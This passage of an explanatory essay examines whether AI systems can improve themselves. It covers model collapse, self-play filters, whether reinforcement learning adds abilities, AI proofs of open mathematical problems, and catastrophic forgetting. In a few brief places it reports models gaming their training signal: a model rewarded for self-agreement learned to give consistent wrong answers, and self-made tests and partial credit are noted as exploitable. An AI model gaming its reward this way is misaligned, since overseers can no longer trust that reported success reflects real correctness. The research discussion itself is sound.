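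The self-play also relied on people more than its name suggests. The theorems came from human mathematics problems. The researchers read the conjecturer's output, noted its flaws and wrote instructions telling the guide to mark down statements with those flaws.

### Model collapse

These gains seem to contradict a well-known finding that models get worse when they train on the output of earlier models. The simplest example uses a normal distribution, or bell curve. Suppose its variance, which measures how spread out the values are, is 100. We draw 100 samples and fit a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those samples most probable. Then we discard the samples, draw 100 new ones from the fitted distribution, and repeat.

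The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. That mean is, by construction, the point that makes this average smallest, so the result is usually a little lower than it would be if measured from the true mean. On average,

new variance = old variance × (1 − 1/100)

The expected variance is 99 after one round and 98.01 after two. After 100 rounds it is 100 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37, and after 500 rounds it is less than 1. If the values were heights, nearly everyone in the later rounds would be about the same height.

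Dividing by 99 instead of 100 corrects the bias and keeps the expected variance constant. But *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proves that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1. Random errors multiply from round to round, so a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) finds that biased estimates speed up the collapse.

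When models learn from text that other models generated, rare things disappear first. If one word in a thousand is "heron", a sample of 100 words has about a 90% chance of not containing it. A model that copies the frequencies in that sample will never write "heron", and neither will any model trained only on its output.

Shumailov and colleagues also tested a language model, Meta's small OPT-125m. They trained it on Wikipedia articles, had it write a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. Later models predicted real Wikipedia text less well. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with church architecture, but the fifth-generation model wrote about something translated into more than 100 languages. In a second experiment, the researchers kept a random 10% of the original articles in every round, and later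 models got only slightly worse. They also trained those models for twice as many passes over the data, so the improvement may not be due to the original articles alone.

### Keeping the original data

Developers usually keep their old data when they get more. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared replacing the data in each round with adding the new synthetic data to everything collected so far. Small language models trained on children's stories got worse from round to round when the data was replaced, but stayed as good as the first model or became slightly better when it accumulated. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the benefit came from keeping a fixed source of data, whether or not people wrote it.

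The researchers explain the difference with a simple linear model. If the first round produces 1 unit of error, replacement adds another unit each round, so the error after 100 rounds is 100 units. With accumulation, the second round adds only 1/4, the third 1/9 and the fourth 1/16, and the total never exceeds about 1.64, however many rounds there are. More data alone would not be enough, because if each round used a larger but entirely synthetic dataset, the additions would be 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and the total would grow slowly without limit.

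Researchers disagree about how far this protection extends. In an experiment on pictures of faces, the error still rose slowly with accumulation, and details such as glasses disappeared. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulation works under standard statistical assumptions, even as the original data become a vanishing share of the total. It also constructs cases where those assumptions fail and collapse is arbitrarily fast. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites work arguing that accumulation only delays collapse and that each round may need fresh real data.

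Some of the disagreement is about what "model collapse" means. *Position* (2025) points out that researchers use the term both for losing rare cases and for drifting until the output hardly resembles the original. The face models lost rare cases but did not drift that far. Avoiding collapse also doesn't guarantee improvement. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on accumulated data can end up worse than one trained on the real data alone.

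### Zenil's argument

Hector Zenil, a researcher at King's College London, and two colleagues use model collapse to argue against self-improvement. The argument in Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim's *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) has three steps:

1. If a model trains a successor to reproduce its output, the best possible result is an exact copy, which is no better than the original.
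2. In practice the successor sees only a limited sample. Copying from N samples reduces diversity, measured as the chance that two random outputs differ, by an average of 1/N each round.
3. Processing data can't create information about the outside world that the data didn't contain. This is a standard theorem called the data-processing inequality.

A model that learns only by copying itself therefore cannot reliably improve and will tend to get worse. The mathematics is sound, though the loss in the second step is small for large samples. With a million samples per round, diversity would take almost 700,000 rounds to halve. Real networks also make other errors, which can damage them much sooner.

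The argument assumes that the successor's only aim is to imitate, that each round's output replaces the earlier data, and that nothing outside the model affects what it learns. New human data breaks the last two assumptions. Zenil and colleagues show that if a share of each round's data comes from the real world, and copying is otherwise exact, then

new error = old error × (1 − share of real data)

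With a 10% share, the error falls to about a tenth in 22 rounds. The error can still approach zero even if the share shrinks towards zero. If the share is 1/2 in the first round, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, the error after 99 rounds is 1% of what it was. But if the share shrinks faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half its starting value.

Human examples also help with variety. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, had models write 1,000 requests each and estimated the number of distinct kinds. Without examples, DeepSeek-V4 produced the equivalent of 12 kinds and GPT-5.5 about 11. When the researchers drew on a set of 175 sample requests to prompt the model, the number rose to 29.

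The assumption about imitation fails when a checker filters the training data. Suppose a model proves a certain theorem in 10% of its attempts. A successor that copies all those attempts will also succeed about 10% of the time. If a proof checker first removes the failures, the successor copies only correct proofs, which are better than the model's typical output, so training pushes its success rate towards 100%.

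This doesn't violate the data-processing inequality, because the checker's verdicts are an additional input. Zenil and colleagues distinguish two ways such an input can help. Running a program reveals something its code already determined but the model hadn't worked out, while an experiment can reveal something that no amount of computation on the existing data would have shown.

Zenil and colleagues accept that their argument doesn't apply to self-play, proof checkers or experiments. They say self-improvement needs "symbolic model synthesis", which means building explicit programs, equations or theories and testing them. A neural network that does this meets the requirement. The model in *Absolute Zero* writes programs and runs them, so it meets at least part of it. Zenil and colleagues even describe some leading models, including Fable and Astra, as no longer purely statistical. Their argument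 therefore holds for a system that only copies itself, but it doesn't show that current systems can't improve themselves.

Their more serious worry is about the checker. The rules of chess never need to improve, but an intelligence explosion would take a system into subjects where it had to devise new tests. If it produces both the tests and the answers, it may come to count answers as correct merely because they agree with its own tests.

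### How much depends on the filter

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) measured what happens to self-play when the filter is removed. They had Qwen3-4B-Base write Python programs and predict their outputs, much as in *Absolute Zero*. In some runs, a filter admitted only programs that ran without error and gave the same output twice. In others, almost anything the model wrote went into the training data.

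The model's accuracy began at 14%. With the filter, it rose to 67–71%, even when the only reward was for agreement among the model's own answers. Without the filter, it fell below 1% in every run, even when the reward was for matching Python's output. Some programs gave a different result each time they ran, so the model could learn nothing useful from their recorded outputs. When the reward was for agreement, the model learned to give the same answer every time, whether or not it was right.

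The filter did not have to be perfect. With agreement as the reward, accuracy was still 65% when the filter let through 20% of the bad programs, but it fell to 0.4% when the filter let through 40%. Even with a perfect filter, learning in one run slowed after 160 steps and stopped after about 440. Late in filtered training, fewer than 1% of the proposed problems were both valid and suitably difficult. Pu and colleagues suggest adding outside problems from time to time.

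They conclude that filtering the problems matters more than the choice of reward, but that may not hold everywhere. The models that Shafayat and colleagues trained on majority votes collapsed even though people had written all the problems, so good problems do not guarantee good answers. A longer run might have exposed the same weakness here. A filter can also be biased, and *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) shows mathematically, for a simple statistical model, that whether filtered data improve a model depends on the amount of data and on the filter's strictness and bias.

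### Where outside checks exist

Yu and colleagues find that most self-play research on language models is about programming and mathematics, where tests and proof checkers are available. Other studies use checks that are nearly as good. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), a model writes optimisation problems, such as finding the cheapest delivery schedule, and an established program calculates the best value. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) trains agents on long tasks in software environments, without human-written tasks or demonstrations. It checks whether the environment ends up in the right state, such as having the correct item in the shopping basket. The proposer, which writes the tasks, did better when it could explore the environment first.

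Tasks involving images are harder, because no program can determine with certainty what a picture shows. *Perturb, Repair, Verify* (2026) trains one model both to check whether a description matches a picture and to correct the description. The model's accuracy at checking rose by 7.8 points in an independent test. But the paper warns that a checker trained this way can reinforce its own mistakes in interpreting images.

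For creative writing or a business plan, the usual substitute is a model that acts as judge. Yu and colleagues tested nine models on 150 comparisons designed to reveal whether length, formatting or a confident tone would mislead them. The models' average accuracy in picking the better answer ranged from 36% to 54%, which is no better than chance for most of them. With written criteria, the range rose to 64% to 84%. A system that trains against such a judge can still exploit the remaining errors.

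Premise 2 is therefore false as a general claim. In programming and formal mathematics, systems can produce data they lacked and improve by training on it, although the gains so far have tended to level off. The premise is still largely true of current systems on tasks without a reliable check. Many scientific questions fall in between, because an experiment is an excellent outside check but usually takes much longer than running a program.

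## Can a system reach goals that no training example shows how to reach?

Having a model write its own problems and a checker mark its answers doesn't help with a problem that the model never solves. If all its attempts fail, every advantage is zero and training doesn't change the model. A defender of premise 2 could say that a reward-trained system can't learn to solve such a problem until somebody shows it a solution.

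### When successes are rare

Suppose a model solves a certain problem once in 10,000 attempts, and each training step gives it 16 attempts. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^16 ≈ 0.0016

or 0.16%. On average, the training program would have to return to the problem about 625 times before it got any signal from it.

Developers can improve these odds in several ways. Suppose that a solution has four steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time, so it gets all four right only once in 10,000 attempts. Developers can start with easier problems. If practice on single steps raises the success rate for each to 50%, the model solves the whole problem 6.25% of the time, and 64% of groups of 16 attempts contain a success. Developers can also give partial credit, which requires no earlier practice. If a correct first step is rewarded, 81% of groups contain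 a rewarded attempt, although the model may learn to take first steps that earn credit but don't lead to a solution. A hint that gives away the first two steps raises the success rate to 1% and the share of groups with a success to 15%, but the model must later manage without the hint. Without any of these methods, making 512 attempts instead of 16 raises the chance of a success to only 5% and takes 32 times as much compute.

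*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) tested how much help a model needs. Three small language models learned two operations on a string of five digits. One operation moves the first digit to the end. The other adds 3 to the first digit, starting again from 0 after 9. Together they turn 12345 into 23451 and then into 53451. The models performed each operation almost perfectly on its own. But none of them solved any of the 150 test problems that required a sequence of two to four operations, including both kinds, in 64 attempts at each problem.

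Qu then applied the same reinforcement learning to each model, either directly or after training it on some worked examples of combined operations. The table gives the percentage of single attempts that succeeded on the test problems.

| Worked examples of combinations | Qwen3-1.7B, before and after | Gemma-3-1B, before and after | Qwen2.5-1.5B, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0 | 0, 47.6 | 0, 0 |
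| 100 | 6.4, 45.2 | 54.8, 97.9 | 4.6, 31.1 |
| 300 | 75.1, 98.8 | 96.0, 98.9 | 19.2, 86.8 |

Without examples, the two Qwen models learned nothing. With 100 examples they succeeded about 5% of the time, and reinforcement learning raised that about sevenfold. Gemma did learn without examples, but according to the training logs, it could already solve 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before reinforcement learning, and those rare successes were apparently enough to start from.

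In this experiment, premise 2 holds for a model whose success rate is effectively zero and fails once something raises that rate a little. Worked examples were enough to raise it, even though they showed only how to combine operations in general, not how to solve the test problems. A success doesn't always lead to learning, though. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) challenges the assumption that a model can learn any problem on which it sometimes earns a reward.

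### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning enables a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. They usually test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

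If a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, its pass@1 on that problem is 1% and its pass@256 is 1 − 0.99^256, or about 92%. Researchers average these scores over a set of problems.

Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@256. Suppose a model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 1% of the time. Its average pass@1 is 5.5%, and its average pass@256 is about 96%. If training raises the first success rate to 90% and lowers the second to 0, pass@1 rises to 45% but pass@256 falls to 50%. The model is now far more useful to someone who asks only once, but it can no longer solve the second problem.

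*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports roughly this result in real models. It compares models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics test, the original version of a 32-billion-weight model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In one training run, the success rate for single attempts on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

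With so many attempts, a model might reach the right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On one test, the original model had solved 25 such problems, 24 of them with at least one properly reasoned attempt. They also examined a model trained on solutions written by a stronger model, and it beat its original version at every number of attempts. A small model can therefore acquire new ways of reasoning, but here it learned them from the stronger model's solutions, not from reward.

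These results might reflect too little training. ProRL, a 2025 method from the chipmaker NVIDIA, runs reinforcement learning for thousands of steps on a wide mixture of tasks. Its developers reported that the trained model could solve some problems that the original model could not solve even with extensive sampling. A follow-up paper, *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), describes the second version, a model with 1.5 billion weights. It trained for 3,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, puzzles and following instructions, with 16 attempts per problem, and by then had stopped improving much. Another 535 steps, which took 134 hours, raised its mathematics score only from 61.7 to 62.0. When Liu and colleagues instead gave it 512 attempts per problem, it reached 62.6 in 98 hours and 63.0 in 174. More attempts helped, but the gain was only 1.3 points, and on some tests neither method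 produced consistent gains. Liu and colleagues suggest that even 512 attempts may be too few for some of the harder problems.

*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) is the broadest 2026 comparison and covers 20 released models, including the second version of ProRL. Each model and the original model it was trained from made eight attempts at each problem in mathematics and physics. Yang divided each gain into three parts: answering more often before running out of space, being right more often when an answer is given, and solving problems that the original model finished but got wrong all eight times. After subtracting the problems that only the original model solved, the third part never exceeded 2.1 percentage points.

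Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, just 3.5% held up as real gains when Yang took more samples or read the answers. The ProRL model's entire gain in physics came from finishing within its space limit. But these findings depend partly on which problems count as newly solved. If one also counts problems that the original model never got right but sometimes ran out of space on, ProRL's net gain in newly solved problems is 6.7 points. All 20 models also started from versions that could already reason at length, so reinforcement learning may have had less to add.

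A controlled experiment by Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, suggests the opposite. They trained a small network from scratch to rewrite strings of letters by fixed rules, so they knew everything it had learned. The network then had to reduce a long string to a single letter within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, working step by step would have exceeded that limit. Before RL post-training, the model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts at each. Afterwards, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts.

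The trained model had learned shortcuts. For example, if the rules turn "ae" into "c" and "bc" into "a", then "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". The model learned to go from "bae" to "a" in one step, though it had never seen that step in pretraining and the reward covered only the format and the final letter. Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, also learned shortcuts for simplifying logic circuits. Before reinforcement learning, it rarely solved the circuits that needed shortcuts, even in 1,024 attempts. Afterwards, with 16 attempts, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at four increasing levels of difficulty.

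These findings conflict less than they seem to. With a longer limit, the original models could presumably have solved more of the problems step by step, and Yang would attribute some of the improvement to finishing within the limit. But the models still learned a shorter method, which would matter in research, where the long route may take years. The result also depends on pretraining. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), reinforcement learning helped most when pretraining had included a limited number of hard problems, raising pass@128 on even harder ones by more than 22 points. It helped much less when pretraining had already covered the skills thoroughly.

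Outside help can also extend the range of problems a model can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that finds problems at or just beyond a model's limit, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then applies reinforcement learning. Both pass@1 and pass@256 rose in models from three families. Hints helped less in Yang's comparison, where two released models trained with them gained at most 1.8 points in newly solved problems.

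The same numbers can support either side. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, trained a model with about a billion weights on school mathematics. Its pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and its pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. They conclude that the model already had the knowledge, which is fair for the 94.5% of problems it could solve before training. But a new ability would also produce a rise in pass@256, where Yue and colleagues saw a fall. The question also affects budgets. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, describes a team that cancelled a long training run because its model, given 64 attempts at each of 30 problems, solved 20 before reinforcement learning and 19 after. The test was small, and the team had never tried the prolonged training for which ProRL's developers claim larger gains.

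The dispute matters less for premise 2 than its prominence suggests. If one in 10,000 of a model's attempts produces a proof that nobody has written before, training that only makes such successes more common still produces a system that finds new proofs. The narrowing that Yue and colleagues observed would limit progress if each round of training made some problems easier but left the model no longer able to solve others.

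### Problems nobody had solved

By the middle of 2026, an OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946, as Kucharski describes in *Solving maths won’t solve intelligence*. Erdős thought that however one arranges n points on a flat surface, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can be only slightly larger than n. The model showed that some arrangements have far more. The mathematician Tim Gowers said he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal "without any hesitation" if a human had written it. After this result, the view in the 2025 forum essay that credited AlphaStar with 60,000 years of practice was no longer tenable. Its premise was that language models had not produced a single correct and novel idea in any academic field, and it expressed doubt that they would do so even with a million times more data and computation.

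An open problem is a good test because no solution is available to copy. In September 2026 OpenAI solved a much more famous one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move and are used to design aircraft and forecast the weather. Mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether a smooth flow in three dimensions must stay smooth or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time, a breakdown called a singularity. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a singularity can form. The proof starts with a fluid at rest and applies a smooth force. The fluid forms a vortex that spirals inward, stretches and spins ever faster, while the fluid's total energy stays finite.

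On 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had resolved two of the Millennium Prize problems, OpenAI set a new internal model to work on all six open problems. The researcher Noam Brown said "We didn't expect it to solve any", according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). Copies of the model worked in groups as agents that could run programs, read a stored copy of the internet and message others in their group. For the Navier-Stokes problem, people told some groups to try to prove that flows stay smooth and others to try to prove the opposite.

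They also supplied easier problems, including the same question for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, or internal friction. Nearly 100 agents worked on this for about 50 hours and found a singularity without any outside force. OpenAI's staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, used another AI system, Codex, to collect the most useful findings from each, and passed these on. Partway through, they replaced the model with a version trained for longer. A group of about 10,000 agents finished the proof 88 hours after the first agents had started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and check it.

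The work on Navier–Stokes took 130 billion tokens of output. In *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026), an interview with the OpenAI researcher, Dwarkesh Patel compares this to one person thinking full-time for 4,000 years. Brown says that using many agents gets more thinking done without waiting years for it, though less efficiently than if a single agent held everything in view.

The agents also had a lot of human mathematics to build on. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the approach to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain. Most researchers in the area were using computer simulations to look for singularities. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa instead built a flow from an infinite series of layers that each behave well alone but break down when combined. By 2023 they had produced a singularity this way in a version of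 the Euler equations. But adding up the layers made the outside force irregular, and the prize problem requires a smooth one. The remaining step was to find a series of layers whose combined force stays smooth. According to OpenAI, this requires the large terms in the equations to cancel very precisely. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

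Two other people, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, came close at the same time. They had spent nearly a year on related problems with the help of several AI models, including OpenAI's, and by 22 August they had a checked proof for the Euler equations with an outside force. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether the pair's drafts, which they had worked on in Codex, had become training data, and The Pioneer reports that he got no answer. OpenAI says that nobody looked at the pair's work and that its own proofs differ significantly, but it also says it cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped to improve its models.

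This question about credit is serious, but even the least favourable answer would not mean the result was copied. Buckmaster and Alpöge had not solved the prize problem, and their unverified result on Navier–Stokes was for a somewhat easier version. The solution could not have been in the training data because it didn't exist yet. The data did contain the previous method, the reasons it fell short, and centuries of other mathematics, all of which a human mathematician would also have had.

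The agents overcame the rarity of successes with versions of the usual remedies. People gave them an easier problem first and other groups' results as hints, and the agents made an enormous number of attempts. But the system didn't have to learn the solution through reward. A model in training needs successes often enough to change its weights, whereas the agents had to find a proof only once. If 10,000 independent attempts each had a 1 in 10,000 chance, at least one would succeed 63% of the time. The agents' attempts were not independent, and their chances could have been much better because they built on one another's findings. The checked proof can then serve as a training example for a later model.

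Both this result and the one about Erdős's conjecture construct an example to refute the idea that something is impossible. Dwarkesh Patel notes that AI has made much more progress on work of this kind than on new theories. The successes were also selected, since OpenAI's effort covered six Millennium problems and solved one. These successes still refute premise 2 in its strong form, because a reward-trained system reached a goal that nobody had reached before. They are weaker evidence about goals that have no reliable check.

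### Goals without examples or quick checks

No public archive shows in detail how people run a company successfully for 30 years, so Reed's point about raising money applies to this goal too. The result also takes 30 years to arrive. To calculate advantages from 16 attempts, a developer would need to run 16 companies from the same starting conditions, for a combined 480 years. Even then, the developer could learn little from a single number per company about which of its thousands of decisions had mattered.

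One remedy is to give the system partial credit based on monthly sales, staff turnover or customers' complaints, but short-term measures can mislead. A manager can raise this year's profit by cutting the research that next decade's products depend on. Simulated companies would give faster results, but the results would be only as reliable as the simulations' assumptions about customers and competitors. Kucharski adds that people may not agree on what a good result is. In 1794 Prussia adopted a legal code of more than 17,000 articles that tried to settle every possible case in advance. Judges still met cases it didn't cover and had to interpret it.

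People who run a company for 30 years have not practised the whole task beforehand. They rely on what they learned in shorter, simpler jobs and correct themselves as they go. A system could do the same if its skills carried over to situations it had not trained on. Researchers can test this on a small scale, as Abdulsalam and colleagues did in their circuit experiment. One logical shortcut was absent from both the worked examples and the training problems that required shortcuts, but it resembled the ones the model had learned. The model applied it correctly in 7 of the 9 test circuits where the researchers looked for it.

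Yang's comparison tests a larger change of subject, from mathematics to physics. All 20 models had trained on competition mathematics, and nearly all of those whose training mixture was published had little or no physics in their reinforcement learning. Sixteen started from versions that already finished nearly all their physics answers within the length limit. In all 16, the accuracy of finished physics answers rose, by about 3 points on average. Yang then examined a sample of problems that the trained models got right more often and looked for the step that had made the difference. In all 26 cases where there was such a step, the original model had also written it in some of its attempts. The models had become better at using physics knowledge they already had, which would help in a new job only to the extent that they already had the relevant knowledge.

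Agents may have more room for discovery in tasks where they act and see the consequences. *KARL* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train agents to carry out research tasks over many steps. After three rounds of training, the trained model's best of two attempts scored higher than the original model's best of 16. Sixteen attempts are too few to show that the original model could never have done as well, but the result fits Yue and colleagues' suggestion that interacting with an environment might produce abilities that giving single answers does not.

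An environment can also change because of what the system does. The 2025 forum essay argues that AlphaStar had an advantage in a five-game match, but that a professional who played it a hundred times in a month would learn how it plays and exploit its weaknesses, while its weights stayed the same. A system running a company would also face competitors who adapt, and it would have to learn from a few expensive mistakes rather than the thousands of attempts it can make at a proof.

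## Why do neural networks forget what they have learned?

A system running a company would have to learn from this year's mistakes without losing what it learned last year. According to premise 3 of the sceptics' argument, current systems can't do this because learning something new destroys what they learned before, so skills never accumulate. Researchers call this abrupt loss of earlier skills catastrophic forgetting, and it can happen even in a model with only two weights.

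### Forgetting with two weights

The model multiplies each of two inputs by a weight and adds the results:

output = w1 × x1 + w2 × x2

Task A requires an output of 2 when the inputs are (1, 1), which the weights (w1, w2) = (1, 1) produce. Task B requires an output of 3 when the inputs are (1, 0). Because the second input is 0, w2 has no effect on the output for B, so gradient descent does not change it. Training on B instead raises w1 from 1 to 3, which gives the right output for B but raises the output for A from 2 to 4. Training did not prevent this because the loss measured only the error on B.

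Yet the weights (3, −1) solve both tasks, since 3 − 1 = 2 and 3 − 0 = 3. The model misses this solution only because it learns one task after the other. Suppose training instead alternates between the tasks, each time making the smallest change to the weights that gives the right answer. From (3, 1), training on A moves the weights to (2, 0), and training on B moves them to (3, 0). The next round moves them to (2.5, −0.5) and then to (3, −0.5). Each round halves the remaining distance to (3, −1).

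*Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) explains that the same holds for larger networks. A network that forgets one task while learning another can learn both if training mixes their examples. A network can also be too small to learn all its tasks. For example, two weights can't in general satisfy three unrelated tasks, whatever the order of training.

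### How abrupt the loss is

In the 1980s, researchers knew that new learning would disrupt old learning, but some expected the disruption to be mild. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues suggested in 1986 that the effects of the many small weight changes for a new task on earlier tasks would mostly cancel out.

*Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes a 1989 experiment by Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen. Their network first learned 17 sums that involve adding 1, such as 9 + 1 and 1 + 9, until it got all of them right. It then practised only the 17 corresponding sums with 2. Within five rounds, its score on the old sums fell from 100% to 20%. After five more it was 1%, and by the fifteenth round the network could not answer any of the old sums.

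People forget more gradually. French compares the result with a 1959 experiment in which volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. They slowly forgot the first pairs as they learned the second set.

Wrong answers can make forgetting look worse than it is, though. Some networks that seemed to have forgotten everything relearned the old material very quickly, so their weights must still have contained much of it. Later work found that networks sometimes lose more of the old material than this fast relearning suggests.

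French argues that networks forget because they store everything in a single set of weights, which is also what makes them useful. A network that learns to recognise one spaniel gets better at recognising others because it uses the same weights for all of them. But changing those weights to recognise lorries can also affect how well it recognises every spaniel.

Any system that learns therefore has to balance plasticity, the ability to learn from new data, with stability, the ability to keep what it has already learned. A language model with fixed weights is perfectly stable but, in the narrow sense of learning, not plastic at all. A model trained in the ordinary way on new data alone is highly plastic but unstable. Researchers have developed three main families of methods for improving both.

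### Replaying old data

Replay mixes old examples with new ones, as the alternating practice did in the two-weight model. Training usually reduces the sum of the losses on the old and new examples.

If a developer keeps every example for replay, storage and computation grow with each new task. According to van de Ven and colleagues, companies often use even more computation by periodically retraining the whole network from scratch on all their data. But keeping a skill usually takes less practice than learning it, so replaying a small sample of old examples can be enough.

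Developers can also use replay when the old data are gone. In 1995 Anthony Robins proposed feeding random inputs into the trained network and recording its outputs before new training begins. Developers can then mix these input-output pairs, which record how the network already behaves, with the new examples. French reports that this reduces forgetting considerably, though less than real examples do.

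The two-weight model suggests why random inputs are a poorer substitute. After the model has learned task A, the input (2, 2) produces 4, and rehearsing that pair protects A completely. The input (0, 1) produces 1, but rehearsing that pair holds w2 at 1, which rules out the solution (3, −1) and preserves an unneeded output at the expense of the answer to task A.

### Penalising changes to important weights

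Another approach keeps no old examples and instead discourages changes to the weights that matter most for old tasks. The best-known version is elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. It adds a penalty to the loss:

total loss = loss on the new task + (λ / 2) × sum of F × (weight − old weight)²

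The sum runs over all the weights. F measures a weight's importance, meaning how sharply the loss on the old task would rise if that weight moved. The number λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. The penalty acts like a spring pulling each weight back towards its old value, with stiffer springs on the more important weights.

In the two-weight model, let the loss on a task be half the square of its error. Both weights are equally important for task A, because both inputs are 1, so F is 1 for each. With λ also set to 1, training on task B minimises

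½ (w1 − 3)² + ½ (w1 − 1)² + ½ (w2 − 1)²

The lowest point is at (2, 1). The model then answers 3 instead of 2 on A and 2 instead of 3 on B, so it is wrong by 1 on both. Changing λ only changes how the error is divided between A and B, and the two errors always add up to 2. With λ at 9, for example, w1 is 1.2, and the errors are 0.2 on A and 1.8 on B.

The method fails here because it treats each weight separately. It registers that raising w1 harms task A and that lowering w2 harms task A, but not that doing both together is harmless. A full importance matrix also contains a term for each pair of weights, and with it the penalty becomes

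½ (w1 + w2 − 2)²

This penalty is zero whenever the two weights add up to 2. At (3, −1) both the penalty and the loss on B are zero, so training can solve B without harming A. But the number of entries in the full matrix is the square of the number of weights, so a model with a billion weights would need a billion billion entries. Kirkpatrick and colleagues therefore kept only the diagonal of the matrix, which holds the terms for single weights. Later methods use approximations that also keep some of the terms for pairs of weights.

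The diagonal version works better in large networks than this example suggests. In a large network, many different settings of the weights solve a task equally well, so one that solves the new task probably lies close to the old weights. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits. For each new task, they rearranged the pixels of every image in a new fixed order. With plain training, the network forgot the earlier arrangements. A penalty of equal strength on every weight protected the first task but left the network too little freedom to learn the second. With elastic weight consolidation, the network learned a long series of tasks with only a modest rise in errors. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated this kind of test in a study also called *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They confirmed that networks forget much less with this method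 than with plain training, but learn new tasks slightly less efficiently.

A harder test used ten Atari games, with a top score of 10 for playing all of them at human level or better. An agent that trained on the games in turn without the penalty stayed below 1, because it could never play more than one game well at a time. With the penalty, it learned several games but scored lower than ten separate networks. The improvement can't be attributed to the penalty alone, since the agent also had a short-term store of experience and a few reserved weights for each game.

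Kirkpatrick and colleagues also found that their importance scores underestimated how much some weights mattered. When they changed a trained agent's weights only in ways that should have made no difference according to the scores, the agent played worse. Each new task adds more springs, so these errors could build up over many tasks.

### Giving tasks separate weights

The surest way to prevent forgetting is to store each task in separate weights. The two-weight model could keep (1, 1) for task A and use a second pair, (3, 1), for task B. Training on B then couldn't make the model worse at A.

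*The Future of Continual Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, by Bell, Quarantiello and colleagues, describes several methods for reducing forgetting. Progressive neural networks freeze the existing weights and add a new subnetwork for each task. PackNet removes the less useful connections and marks which weights belong to which task.

A network that adds parts for every task keeps growing, while one of fixed size has less and less room for each task. Keeping tasks completely separate also prevents the network from using what it learned on one task to learn another. Someone who plays the piano usually finds the violin easier to learn, but a new set of weights for the violin would contain nothing learned from the piano. Networks built from reusable modules are meant to avoid this by sharing some parts between tasks.

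The system also needs a way to select which weights to use. In the two-weight model, the input is enough to identify the task, because A always has (1, 1) and B always has (1, 0). If B instead required an output of 3 for (1, 1), where A requires 2, no single pair of weights could fit both tasks. A separate pair for each task would work, but only if the model also received a signal indicating which task it was doing.

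### When nobody names the task

In *Three types of incremental learning*, van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022) measured how much this information matters. They divided the ten handwritten digits into five pairs, trained a network on one pair after another, and then tested it in three ways. In the easiest test, the network was given the pair each image came from and only had to choose between the two digits. In a harder test, it had to identify whether the digit was the first or second of its pair, without being given the pair. In the hardest, it had to pick the right digit from all ten. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

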